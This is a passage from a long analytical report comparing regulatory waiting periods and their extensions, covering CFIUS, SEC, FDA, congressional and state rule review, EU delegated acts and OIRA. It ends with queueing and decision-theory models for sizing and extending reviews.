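A second stage, the investigation, can take up to 45 more days. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* lists the grounds for it: the Committee has found a threat that the parties have not yet removed, a foreign government controls the buyer, or the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control. A purchase by a state-owned company can therefore go to investigation because of who the buyer is, before anyone has found a particular danger.

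The Committee's chair can extend an investigation once, by 15 days, in "extraordinary circumstances". Under the regulations, in the copy that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026, the head of one of the departments leading the case must sign a written request that describes the circumstances "with particularity". The department head can delegate the power to make the request only to a deputy or an official of similar rank. These requirements make it hard to use the extension routinely to clear a backlog.

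If the Committee still has concerns, it can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The four periods add up to 120 days. Presidents have prohibited 11 deals, by the Congressional Research Service's count.

The parties can go past 120 days by withdrawing and refiling their notice with the Committee's consent. Suppose the Committee accepts a notice on day 0 and the investigation is due to end on day 90. On day 87 the two sides are still negotiating over who may enter a research laboratory, so the parties withdraw the notice. The Committee accepts a new one on day 95, which starts another 45-day review and, if needed, another 45-day investigation that could last until day 185.

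Unlike merging companies that pull and refile, CFIUS parties can withdraw and refile late in the investigation, and the regulations set no maximum number of rounds. They agree to do so because the Committee may otherwise recommend that the President block the deal. The Committee's formal limits are therefore strict only when it acts without the parties' consent.

CFIUS treats late answers more abruptly than the European Commission does. The parties normally have three business days to respond to a follow-up question, and if they miss that limit, the Committee can reject the whole notice, which would force them to start again. The 2018 law requires the Committee to comment on a draft notice or accept it within ten business days, provided the parties concede that the deal falls under its authority. Several rounds of comments can still take months.

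CFIUS review is unusual because the statute does not treat a deal as cleared when the Committee misses a deadline. Most filings are voluntary, and no general rule bars the parties from closing during the review, though the Committee can order them to wait. Some sensitive deals do require a filing at least thirty days before closing. Parties are safe from later action only once the Committee tells them in writing that it has finished, or the President announces a decision not to act. Those who close without this protection may have to sell the business years later, with the difficulties seen in El Paso, so few careful buyers would take that risk.

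### Share offerings and stock exchange rules

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs two clocks, the first for companies that want to sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, such a company must file a registration statement that describes its business, finances and risks. The statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, or sooner if the SEC agrees, and the company can then complete its sales. An amendment normally restarts the twenty days.

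The SEC cannot extend the review period simply because its staff have more questions. To stop a registration statement from taking effect, it has to bring a formal proceeding and show that the document is incomplete or misleading. On paper, the review period is short and fixed, and the statement takes effect if the SEC does not act.

Almost every company going public gives up the right to have its registration statement take effect automatically after twenty days. It does this by printing a paragraph called a delaying amendment, with wording supplied by an SEC rule, on the front of the statement. The amendment postpones the effective date until the SEC declares the statement effective or the company files a further amendment.

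Companies do this mainly because share prices can move a great deal in twenty days, and they want the statement to take effect within hours of setting the price. Only the SEC can grant an effective date that precise, and its staff expect answers to their comments first. Companies and their banks are also liable if an effective statement turns out to be misleading, so they would rather hear the staff's objections before the sale. The SEC therefore gets an unlimited review period without using a power to extend, because companies want a precise effective date more than an early one.

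The twenty-day rule still matters as a fallback when the reviewer is absent. Some companies let it run during the 2025 government shutdown.

The second clock applies to rules proposed by stock exchanges, including rules that let an exchange list a new kind of fund. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC 45 days from the publication of a proposed rule to approve it, disapprove it or open formal proceedings. The SEC can add up to 45 days if it publishes its reasons or the exchange consents. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, and it can add a final 60 days under the same conditions.

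For a proposal published on 1 March, the deadlines are 15 April, 30 May, 28 August and 27 October. If the SEC extends its review to the full 240 days and does not decide by then, the rule counts as approved. Congress added this automatic approval in 2010.

An exchange thus knows the latest possible decision date on the day the clock starts, and the SEC must publish its reasons each time it extends the deadline without the exchange's consent. The law also limits delay before the clock starts. Once an exchange has filed a proposal and posted it on its website, the SEC has 15 days to send it for official publication. If the SEC is late, the clock runs from the day of the posting. European merger law has no such rule for a draft Form CO. Exchanges can still talk to SEC staff before they file, but they can end those talks by filing.

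Some exchange rules, such as changes to fees, take effect as soon as the exchange files them. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the rule for a full review. Reversing the usual order in this way makes sense where a few weeks under a bad rule do little lasting harm.

### Drug trials

Before testing a new drug on people, a sponsor, usually a company, sends an investigational new drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It contains the results of animal tests, details of how the sponsor makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or earlier if the agency says so. An ethics board must also approve the plan.

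The FDA can stop this by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one in progress. For the earliest trials in people, the main grounds are an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, misleading information given to investigators, or too little information to judge the risk. For later and larger trials, the FDA can also impose a hold if the design clearly cannot meet the trial's aims. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, it must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor first.

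Missing information is a ground for a hold, so the FDA doesn't need a separate rule for stopping the clock. But it can't extend the thirty days just for more time to deliberate. A reviewer with doubts on day 29 must either let the trial start or state an objection that fits one of the grounds for a hold.

A drug trial may begin on day 30 if the FDA has not objected, but once the agency imposes a hold, the sponsor can't begin until the FDA tells it to. For example, if the FDA telephones on day 28 to impose a hold because the first dose looks too high, it has 30 days to send a written explanation. If the sponsor proposes a lower dose and answers every point on day 80, the FDA must reply by day 110. The trial stays on hold even if the agency misses that date. If every trial under the application remains on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

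The thirty-day wait applies once to each application. A sponsor can start another trial under the same application once it has submitted the new plan and the ethics board has approved it. The FDA can impose a hold at any point during a trial. This makes a wrong decision on day 30 less serious, since doctors can stop giving a drug more easily than a court can separate two merged companies. But a later hold cannot protect the first volunteers if the drug harms them at once, so for them the thirty days are the agency's only chance to step in.

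### The clocks compared

The table adds the American merger wait to the designs above. "Days" means calendar days unless the table gives working days.

| Clock | Initial length | Who may extend | Ground | Outer limit | Default on expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | 30 days; 15 for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales | The agency, by second request; the companies, by refiling or agreement | Need for more information | None; usually ends 30 days after the companies comply | Deal may close; agencies can still sue |
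| EU mergers, before filing | None set | Commission staff, in effect, by asking for more in the draft | Incomplete draft | None | Deal stays barred |
| EU mergers, Phase I | 25 working days | A member state or the companies | Request to take over the case; offer of commitments | 35 working days, plus any stopped time | Deal counts as cleared |
| EU mergers, Phase II | 90 working days | The companies; the Commission with their consent | Late offer of commitments; request or agreement | 125 working days, plus any stopped time | Deal counts as cleared |
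| CFIUS | 45 days | The Committee, by a 45-day investigation; its chair, by 15 more days | Unresolved risk, state-controlled buyer or critical infrastructure; extraordinary circumstances | 120 days with the President's 15, but refiling restarts the count | No clearance; the government can still act |
| Share offerings | 20 days | The company, by delaying amendment | None needed | None | Statement takes effect; with a delaying amendment, it waits for the SEC |
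| Exchange rules | 45 days from publication | The SEC | Published reasons or the exchange's consent; formal proceedings for the longest periods | 240 days | Rule counts as approved |
| Drug trials | 30 days | The FDA, by clinical hold | Risk to patients, missing information or other listed defects | None | Trial may start; after a hold, it stays barred |

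## Review periods for new rules in legislatures and the White House

Agencies such as the FTC and the FDA, which make companies wait, must also wait when they write new rules. Legislatures often leave the details of a law to an agency, whose rules then bind the public much as the law does. Review periods give elected politicians a chance to stop a rule that goes further than they intended. The agency gives the notice, and the reviewer is a legislature, one of its committees or the President's staff.

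### The sixty-day wait in Congress

The Congressional Review Act of 1996, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. A major rule, broadly one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the agency publishes it, whichever is later. Other rules can take effect on their normal date once Congress has them.

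Congress can stop a rule by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. Like a law, the resolution needs a majority in both houses and the President's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. It is easier to pass than most laws because a minority of senators can't delay it in the usual ways. After 20 days, 30 of the 100 senators can move it out of a committee that has not acted. Debate lasts at most ten hours. Congress fixed the wording in advance and nobody can propose amendments, so members must reject the whole rule or leave it alone.

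Suppose an agency publishes a major rule on 1 March and Congress receives it the same day. The rule can take effect on 30 April. If members suspect that the agency understated the costs, they can hold hearings and ask for its files, but they can't postpone that date by doing so. The wait gets longer only if both houses pass a resolution disapproving the rule and the President vetoes it. The rule must then wait until one house fails to override the veto or until Congress has been in session for 30 more days, whichever comes first. The wait ends early if either house votes down such a resolution. The President can also waive it by declaring that the rule is necessary for an emergency, criminal law enforcement or national security, or that it carries out a trade agreement.

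Congress can still disapprove a rule after its waiting period ends. Senators can use the fast procedure for 60 session days, which usually takes several months, so Congress could still cancel the rule in June. The rule would then be treated as if it had never taken effect, and the agency could not issue substantially the same rule again without a new law. Cancelling a rule is easier than undoing a merger because there are no combined businesses to separate, but companies that have already bought equipment to comply would not get their money back.

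The Act has a carry-over provision to stop agencies from avoiding review by issuing rules just before Congress goes home for the year. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* (2025) calls it a lookback window. If Congress receives a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a session, it gets a new review period in the next session, starting on the fifteenth working day. The rule can take effect in the meantime. After an election, this allows a new Congress and President to cancel rules that the previous administration issued in its last months.

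### How Congress has used the Act

Congress used the Congressional Review Act only once before 2017, then 16 times that year and three times in 2021 (Hart-Curran, 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*). Ballotpedia (2025) counted 22 successful resolutions in 2025, more than in all earlier years combined, bringing the total to 42. Agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025 (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*).

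All 42 resolutions became law under a president who had replaced one from the other party. Presidents rarely sign a resolution against a rule that their own officials wrote. By December 2025, presidents had vetoed 17 resolutions, including 11 by President Biden in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. For most of a president's term, the sixty days therefore give a rule's opponents time to organise but little chance of stopping it.

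Some of the 2025 resolutions depended on a dispute about when the review period starts. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, approved a plan for the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska in April 2022. According to The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026), the GAO later concluded that the plan was a rule under the Act. President Trump signed a resolution against it on 5 December 2025. The time limit for introducing a resolution starts when Congress receives the agency's report. If the agency never sends one because it doesn't consider its decision a rule, the time limit doesn't start, so it can't expire.

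Jones and Revesz argue in *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that Congress has stretched the Act beyond its text and put long-settled decisions at risk. Revesz ran White House review of rules under Biden, so he is defending decisions of an administration he served. An agency that never reported its decision to Congress has a weak claim to the protection of a deadline, but people who made plans based on that decision have a stronger one because they had no control over whether the agency reported it.

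More resolutions followed in 2026. The White House's *Statements of Administration Policy* include one from May on Senate resolutions against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's withdrawal of earlier guidance. The Act covers the removal of rules as well as their creation, so opponents of deregulation can use it too. Newsroom America lists a House resolution from September against a federal decision on California's pollution standards for harbour boats, and a similar one on ships at berth, scheduled in the Senate for 2 December.

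### Why a committee of Congress cannot order a delay

Congress cannot let a committee postpone a federal rule by itself, because of the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, persuaded an immigration judge to let him remain in the United States. The law allowed either house of Congress to overrule such decisions, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five others, without a debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court held that such an action changes the legal rights of people outside Congress, so it must pass both houses (bicameralism) and go to the President (presentment).

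The Court distinguished this veto from laws that make an agency report a rule and then wait, because under those laws Congress still has to pass legislation to stop the rule. It gave the example of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which it had sent to Congress. In 1973 Congress passed a law that kept those rules from taking effect while it studied them, and it later enacted a revised version. So Congress can lengthen the wait for a single rule only by passing a law. This takes the same votes and signature as cancelling the rule, so members have little reason to ask only for more time.

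The Congressional Review Act, passed thirteen years after *Chadha*, fits this pattern. It imposes the same sixty-day wait on every major rule and extends the wait only after both houses have voted against the rule.

### State committees in Wisconsin and Iowa

*Chadha* applies to the federal Constitution, and state courts decide what their own constitutions allow. Wisconsin's legislature gave much stronger powers to its ten-member Joint Committee for Review of Administrative Rules. Four legislators could effectively veto a rule, according to Stafford Rosenbaum's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Strikes Down Legislative Committee's Veto of Administrative Rules*. The committee could block a proposed rule indefinitely, as the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Evers v. Marklein II* explains, and suspend rules already in force. In 2023 it blocked an update to the state's building code. It also blocked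 a ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation, according to PBS Wisconsin's *Evers, Republicans and the fight over state government power*.

Governor Tony Evers sued in October 2023, challenging five provisions that let the committee "pause, object to, or suspend" rules for varying lengths of time (Grosz 2025, *Evers v. Marklein II*). The governor's *Petitioners' Reply Brief* (2024) argued that a hold changes people's rights whether it lasts "weeks, months, or years". In July 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down all five provisions in *Evers v. Marklein* (2025), holding that they violated bicameralism and presentment. The ruling covered pauses as well as indefinite blocks, so a shorter hold would probably not have saved the committee's power.

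The court rejected its own decisions from 1992 and 2020, which had accepted such powers. The argument for these powers is that agencies can write rules only because the legislature delegated that authority to them, so the legislature may attach conditions to it. The Badger Institute's *Supreme Court gives governor's bureaucrats free rein* criticises the court for adopting the reasoning of *Chadha* instead. It also quotes the majority's observation that the legislature "retains power over the administrative rulemaking process". The legislature can still pass a bill to cancel a rule or narrow the agency's authority, but the governor can veto a bill, and he could not veto a committee vote.

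Iowa still has a committee that can delay rules. Under chapter 17A of the Iowa Code, a new rule normally takes effect 35 days after the state publishes it. The Administrative Rules Review Committee, which has five senators and five representatives, can add 70 days by a two-thirds vote, but only if it needs the time to study the rule. It can also hold a rule, by the same majority, until the end of the legislature's next regular session, which gives both houses time to consider it, and the rule takes effect if they do nothing.

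In 1984, Iowa's voters amended the state constitution to let the two houses cancel a rule without the governor's signature, which protects the legislature's final decision from the presentment objection. The amendment doesn't mention committee delays, so a court that followed Wisconsin's reasoning might still strike them down. But a delay in Iowa is temporary and needs seven of the committee's ten votes, so an agency has less reason to sue than Wisconsin's governor had.

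### Objections to delegated acts in the European Union

European Union laws often let the Commission fill in or update their less important details through delegated acts. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can require that such an act take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within a set period.

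The European Parliament and the Council usually have two months to object to a delegated act after the Commission notifies them of it. Either institution can extend this period once, by two months, without giving a reason. For an act notified on 1 March, the period ends on 1 May, or on 1 July if extended. It ends early if both institutions tell the Commission that they will not object. Some laws set longer periods.

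The European treaty expressly allows either Parliament or the Council to block an act alone, which in American terms is a one-house veto. Delaying an act takes less agreement than blocking it, since an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, including those who are absent, or a qualified majority in the Council. In July 2022, with only days left to object, Parliament voted on a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. The objection received 278 of the 353 votes it needed. The act stood, but members had to take a public position on it before the deadline.

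### White House review and its missing end date

The President's staff review many federal rules before agencies publish them, both as proposals and in final form. *Executive Order 12866* (Federal Register, 1993), signed by President Clinton, assigns this review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the President's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA reviews significant rules, such as those with an annual effect of $100 million or more and those that conflict with another agency's plans.

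OIRA has 90 calendar days to review a rule, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same material and nothing important has changed. Notices that come before a formal proposal get ten working days. OIRA can return a rule to the agency for further work, with a written explanation citing the part of the order it relies on. If it neither returns the rule nor finishes its review in time, the agency may formally publish, much as companies may complete a merger under American law if the waiting period ends without action by the government.

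The extension rule is less clear. OMB's director can extend the review once, in writing, by up to 30 days. The order also allows an extension "at the request of the agency head" but doesn't say how long it may last. *CPR Scholars*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that criticises delays to regulation, treats the order as setting a mandatory 90-day limit with a single 30-day extension. If agency heads can ask for any amount of time, the review has no fixed end. Most agency heads serve at the President's pleasure, so they would find it hard to refuse if the President's staff suggested asking for more time. They are in a similar position to merging companies that sign timing agreements.

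For many years the ambiguity mattered little. Reviews took an average of 50 days between 1994 and 2011, according to *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013), a statement by the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. The average rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013. Curtis Copeland, who studied the delays for the Conference, found that before 2012, fewer than ten reviews a year lasted more than six months. There were 63 in the first half of 2013, nearly 30 percent of the reviews completed in that period.

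These averages can mislead because they count only finished reviews. If nine reviews take 50 days each and a tenth is stuck, the average stays at 50 until OIRA releases the tenth. If that happens on day 500, the average jumps to 95, even though the backlog has shrunk. The 2012 average of 79 days was still within the limit, but by mid-May 2013, 51 reviews at OIRA had been running for more than a year. Conversely, part of the jump to 140 days came from clearing old cases. Of the rules that agencies submitted between September 2012 and February 2013, only 10 percent took more than six months.

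The backlog then shrank, but some reviews still took years. In March 2014 OIRA had 105 rules under review, 21 of them for more than a year and 14 for more than two, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014). A proposal to make companies report on nanoscale materials had been waiting for over three years. The Center thought that such long reviews pointed to hard-to-resolve conflicts with the President's policy.

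Officials gave ACUS several reasons for the delays, including worries about issuing costly or controversial rules in an election year, slower comments from other agencies, and too few staff at OIRA. Staffing and slow comments affect how quickly OIRA can examine a rule, but concern about an election is a reason to hold a rule after the examination is finished, which an open-ended review period allows.

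The official figures also leave out some of the waiting. According to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013), agency employees told Copeland that OIRA sometimes asked for informal reviews before it would accept a rule. Some of these reviews were long, and there was some evidence that OIRA logged rules as received later than agencies had sent them. As with the talks before a European merger filing, a limit on the formal review gave the reviewer a reason to start work before the clock started. ACUS recommended that the clock start once an agency submits a complete rule with its senior officials' approval.

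*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026) reports that OIRA completed 449 reviews in 2025, down from 554 in 2024. Crews writes for a think tank that wants less regulation, but he takes the counts from the government's database. He puts the typical review at about two and a half months, which is within the 90-day period but roughly 50% longer than the average before 2012.

OIRA's workload may grow, because in February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, such as the FTC and the SEC, to send it their draft rules for the first time. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) quotes the order's aim of "Presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch".

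In October 2025 OIRA shortened its review limits to 28 days for most deregulatory actions and 14 days for repealing rules that the agency considers "facially unlawful", meaning unlawful as written. These limits are presumptive, and OIRA can take longer over complex or far-reaching repeals, according to the extract that Regulation Writers published. Dobkin and colleagues report that Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, worried that the change would weaken analysis and coordination between agencies. Repealing a safety rule can do as much harm as writing a bad one, so the shorter limits can't be justified by assuming that repeals are less risky than new rules. The 14-day limit is even harder to defend, because it depends on a legal conclusion that the review ought to test.

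### Who must explain a delay, and who can challenge it

OIRA must give written reasons when it returns a rule but not while it keeps the rule under review, so holding a rule can be easier than rejecting it. Officials told ACUS that OIRA's reluctance to write return letters was one cause of the long reviews. A return letter lets the agency answer the objection or take the dispute to the President, but while the agency is waiting there may be no stated objection to answer.

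ACUS proposed that if OIRA can't finish a review within a reasonable time, and within 180 days at most, it should either explain the delay to the public or return the rule. The proposal would accept reviews twice as long as the order's basic limit, presumably because a later deadline that OIRA met would be better than an earlier one it ignored. ACUS can only make recommendations, so OIRA was free to disregard the proposal.

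Representative Adam Neylon, a member of Wisconsin's committee, publicly explained its decision to block the building code by saying that the code went "far above and beyond legislative intent". A court could have settled this claim about the limits of the agency's legal authority, but the committee acted on its own view and could keep the rule blocked for as long as it liked.

In Iowa, if the committee objects in writing that a rule is unreasonable or beyond the agency's authority, the agency must prove otherwise when someone challenges the rule in court. The objection doesn't delay the rule, so the committee can act on a suspicion without making everyone wait. But this helps only if someone is willing to sue, and the rule may do harm before the court decides.

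People outside government have little power to challenge a long White House review. Clinton's order creates no rights that they can enforce in court. Federal law allows courts to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but a patient or company would normally have to sue the agency, even if OIRA is holding the rule.

The Congressional Review Act also bars courts from reviewing actions under it, as Hart-Curran notes. Even so, on 3 September 2026 a federal judge ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency in a dispute over the waivers that let California set its own pollution standards. The agency had tried to make these waivers subject to cancellation under the Act. *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* (Goldberg, 2026) calls the ruling an "initial blow", and higher courts may disagree with it. If the ruling stands, agencies will probably find it harder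 to give Congress a fresh review period for an old decision by relabelling it as a rule.

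## What theory says about sizing and extending a delay

The thirty-day merger wait is the same whatever the workload, and OIRA exceeded its 90-day limit once reviews piled up. The right length for a wait depends on how fast cases arrive, how fast staff can examine them, how much harm a day's delay does, how much harm a bad case does, and how well a quick first look identifies bad cases. Economists and statisticians have also modelled what happens when companies or reviewers use the waiting period to their own advantage.

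### When cases outrun the staff

Let *a* be the number of cases that arrive per day and *e* the number staff can examine per day. If *a* is larger than *e*, the backlog grows by *a* − *e* cases a day. If the two are equal, the backlog still grows without limit in the long run, because cases arrive unevenly and staff can't recover the hours they lose on quiet days. The queue is stable only if *a* is smaller than *e*.

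If a case may go ahead when the reviewer doesn't respond in time, the backlog stops growing once cases begin to expire. Suppose ten cases arrive a day, the staff examine eight in order of arrival, and the fixed window is thirty days. By day 120 the backlog is 240 cases, or thirty days' work. Some cases that arrive later run out of time, starting around day 150, and from then on two in ten go ahead unexamined. The staff reach the other eight on about the last day of the window, too late to ask a question.

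A sixty-day window delays the first unexamined case until around day 300, but after that two in ten cases still go unexamined. The unexamined share is 1 − *e*/*a* whatever the length of the window. Doubling everyone's wait gives the reviewer another 150 days before cases start to go unexamined, which helps with a temporary surge, such as the tree officer's storm, but not with a permanent shortage of staff.

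Few cases expire when staff have spare capacity. Suppose one team can examine ten cases a day, cases arrive at random, and most examinations are short but a few are long (an exponential distribution). If 9.9 cases arrive a day, about 5 percent would queue for more than thirty days, compared with fewer than one in a million if 9.5 arrive.

The average wait depends on the spread of examination times as well as their average. Suppose 0.8 cases arrive per day and each takes the team exactly one day. A case then waits an average of two days before the team starts on it. If instead 98% of cases take half a day and the other 2% take 25.5 days, the average examination time is still one day and the team is just as busy, but the average wait rises to 26.5 days. The standard formula for the average wait is *a* × *q* / (2 × (1 − *r*)), where *a* is the number of cases arriving per day, *q* is the average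 of the squared examination time and *r* is the share of time the team is busy. The squaring gives rare long cases a lot of weight. *Pooled Testing under Congestion* (2026), a model of laboratories that test samples in batches, has the same feature.

This is a reason to review in two stages, apart from the harm that delay causes. If the team sets a long case aside whenever a short one comes in, the short cases wait less than a fifth of a day on average. But the long cases then take about 86 days from arrival to decision instead of 52.

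A two-stage review still needs enough staff. Let *S* be the number of staff, *u* the staff-days for a first look, *v* the extra staff-days for a full investigation, and *f* the share of cases that the reviewer extends. The queue is stable only if *a* × (*u* + *f* × *v*) is smaller than *S*. Suppose eight notices arrive each working day (*a* = 8), roughly the American rate, a first look takes one staff-day, and a full investigation takes 500 more. Extending 2.1 percent of cases then requires more than 92 staff. A reviewer with 100 staff can keep the queue stable only by extending less than 2.3 percent. Extending 3 percent would create work for 128 staff, so investigations would take longer and longer.

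Being able to extend a waiting period doesn't increase a reviewer's capacity. Under a fixed period, a shortage of staff lets cases through unexamined, whereas a reviewer who can extend the period can hold them until someone is free. This protects the public better, but companies have to wait longer because of the shortage.

### One long wait, or a short one with extensions

If the initial waiting period is *T* days and a fraction *f* of cases are extended by *X* days, the average wait is *T* + *f* × *X* days. With a thirty-day initial period and nine more months, or 270 days, for the 2.1 percent of deals that get a second request, the average wait is 30 + 0.021 × 270, or about 36 days. A fixed window long enough for the same investigations would hold every deal for 300 days.

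For a thousand deals, the extendable window causes about 35,700 deal-days of delay, where a deal-day is one deal delayed by one day. The long fixed window causes 300,000. The 21 deals under investigation wait ten months either way, so the whole reduction comes from shorter waits for the other 979.

As with the tree officer, this comparison assumes that the first look catches every harmful case. Let *h* be the share of deals that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful deals that the first look misses, *H* the harm from each missed deal and *c* the cost of delaying one deal by a day. Suppose the long wait would catch every harmful deal that the first look misses. Per notified deal, the long wait then prevents harm worth *h* × *m* × *H* and adds delay worth *c* × (1 − *f*) × *X*. The extendable window is better if the harm prevented is worth less than the added delay.

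The table applies this to a thousand deals, with each day of delay costing $10,000 per deal. The last column gives the harm per missed deal at which the extendable window loses its advantage.

| Harmful deals | Share missed | Deals missed | Break-even harm per missed deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2 | $1.3 billion |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | $330 million |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | $66 million |

If few deals are harmful and the initial review is reliable, delaying every deal by ten months is justified only if a missed harmful deal would do enormous damage. If harmful deals are common and the initial review catches only one in five, the damage needed to justify the delay is well within what a large merger could cause.

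The table overstates the benefit of a long wait, because time alone doesn't reveal which deals are harmful. In the example above, investigating all eight daily notices in full would take about 4,000 staff. With 100 staff, a longer wait would catch only the missed deals that customers or rivals complained about. If they complained about a quarter of the missed deals, every break-even figure would be four times higher.

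A reviewer who misses too many harmful mergers could also lengthen the initial period a little. Suppose ten more days would cut the number missed per thousand deals from four to three. This would cost 10,000 deal-days, or $100 million, to catch one harmful merger. Making everyone wait ten months would cost about $2.6 billion to catch at most four, or at least $660 million each. The initial period should grow until another day would cost more than the harm it prevents, and that point could well come long before the period covers a full investigation.

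### Letting the deal close and undoing it later

The harm from wrongly allowing a deal also depends on whether the reviewer can undo it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) analyses a regulator who can block a deal at the start, or let it close, learn its effects and then decide whether to reverse it. In the model, θ is the deal's benefit to the public in the first period, which is negative if the deal does harm. The second period counts *n* times as much as the first, and reversing the deal costs *k*. The regulator reverses it only if the future harm, −*n* × θ, is greater than *k*.

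Suppose a merger has a 40 percent chance of benefiting the public by $10 million and a 60 percent chance of harming it by the same amount, and *n* is 5. On average, it does $2 million of harm in the first period. If the regulator lets it close, a good outcome is worth another $50 million later, or $20 million on average, and there is a 60 percent chance that she has to pay to reverse a bad one. The expected total is $18 million − 0.6 × *k*. She should allow this merger if reversing it costs less than $30 million, even though it is probably harmful, and block it if reversal costs more. In the general result, blocking first is right only if the expected benefit is negative and reversal costs more than some threshold.

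The model assumes that the regulator learns nothing unless the deal closes. A waiting period is based on the opposite assumption, that documents and interviews can reveal the deal's effects beforehand. Real mergers are somewhere in between, since staff can read the companies' plans before closing but can't see the new prices. When most of the evidence will come only after closing, a long extension helps little, and it may be better to keep the deal easy to reverse, as the injunction that made Nexstar run TEGNA as a separate business does.

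Companies tend to make mergers expensive to reverse if nothing stops them. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove, under some conditions on profits, that a firm which can choose the cost of reversal, *k*, will set it higher than is best for society. Their example is Facebook, which made a break-up costlier when it began to integrate WhatsApp's platform with its own. El Paso did something similar when it went from holding Pacific Northwest's shares to merging its assets. A ban on closing prevents this for as long as the ban lasts.

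The power to reverse a merger can also deter good ones. Suppose the merger in the example instead has a 60 percent chance of being good for the public and a 40 percent chance of being bad. Either way, the companies would earn $2 million in the first period and, unless the merger is reversed, $10 million in the second. If a bad merger would be reversed after the first period, at a cost to the companies of $30 million, they expect to lose $4 million and will not merge, although the merger would benefit the public on average. Both sides would be better off if the regulator could promise never to reverse it. Clearance by silence in Europe comes close to such a promise, whereas American regulators keep the power to reverse a merger.

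Other models treat the same choice differently. *Ex post or ex ante?* finds that review after closing is best when companies can cheaply supply verifiable evidence about both efficiency gains and market power. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani look for the best mix of experiments before approval and learning afterwards.

### When another day of evidence is worth the delay

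A reviewer who has extended the wait must decide when to stop. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to test a claim without fixing the amount of evidence in advance. After each new piece of evidence, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the evidence so far if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. She stops as soon as the ratio is high enough to accept the claim or low enough to reject it.

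Suppose 60 percent of customers complain about a harmful merger and 20 percent about a harmless one. The likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless starts at 1. Each complaint triples it, and each customer who doesn't complain halves it. A reviewer who accepts a 5 percent chance of objecting to a harmless merger and a 10 percent chance of clearing a harmful one should object when the ratio reaches 18 and clear when it falls to about 0.1. She can object after three complaints in a row, which take the ratio to 27, or clear the deal after four customers in a row don't complain, which takes it to 0.06. If the answers alternate, starting with a complaint, she needs eleven interviews. A fixed quota of six would be more than she needs in the first two cases and too few in the third.

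Wald's thresholds leave out the cost of delay, so a reviewer also has to ask whether another interview is worth the wait. Suppose that clearing a harmful merger costs the public $100 million and blocking a harmless one costs $50 million. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the merger is harmful, either decision has an expected cost of about $33 million. If one more interview will change that chance to either 60 percent or 20 percent, the better decision will then have an expected cost of $20 million either way. The interview reduces the expected cost by about $13 million, so she should wait for it unless the delay costs more than that.

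If a reviewer starts out believing there is a 5 percent chance that a merger is harmful, one complaint raises her estimate to 14 percent, and she would still clear the merger. She would need three complaints in a row to change her mind, and the chance of that is less than 2 percent, so extending the wait would almost certainly delay the deal without changing her decision. A reviewer who is nearly certain of harm should object at once. Extensions are most useful when the reviewer is near the point where she would change her decision.

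*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) applies this reasoning to a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug. Noisy evidence about the drug's quality arrives continuously, and side effects appear as rare, sudden setbacks. The regulator approves the drug when her estimate of its value first rises above a barrier, which falls over time because each new day adds less information. Her uncertainty after *t* days is *V* = 1 / (1/*V*₀ + *t*/σ²), where *V*₀ is her uncertainty at the start and σ² is the noise in the evidence. If *V*₀ is 1 and σ² is 30, uncertainty falls to a half after thirty days, a third after sixty and a quarter after ninety.

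Rare setbacks make a short wait less informative than this formula suggests. If a dangerous product causes a visible accident once every 200 days on average, 86 percent of such products will have had no accident after thirty days. In *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, an earlier version of the theory, Carpenter and Grimmer (2007) found that adding such events to steady evidence can raise the regulator's error rate.

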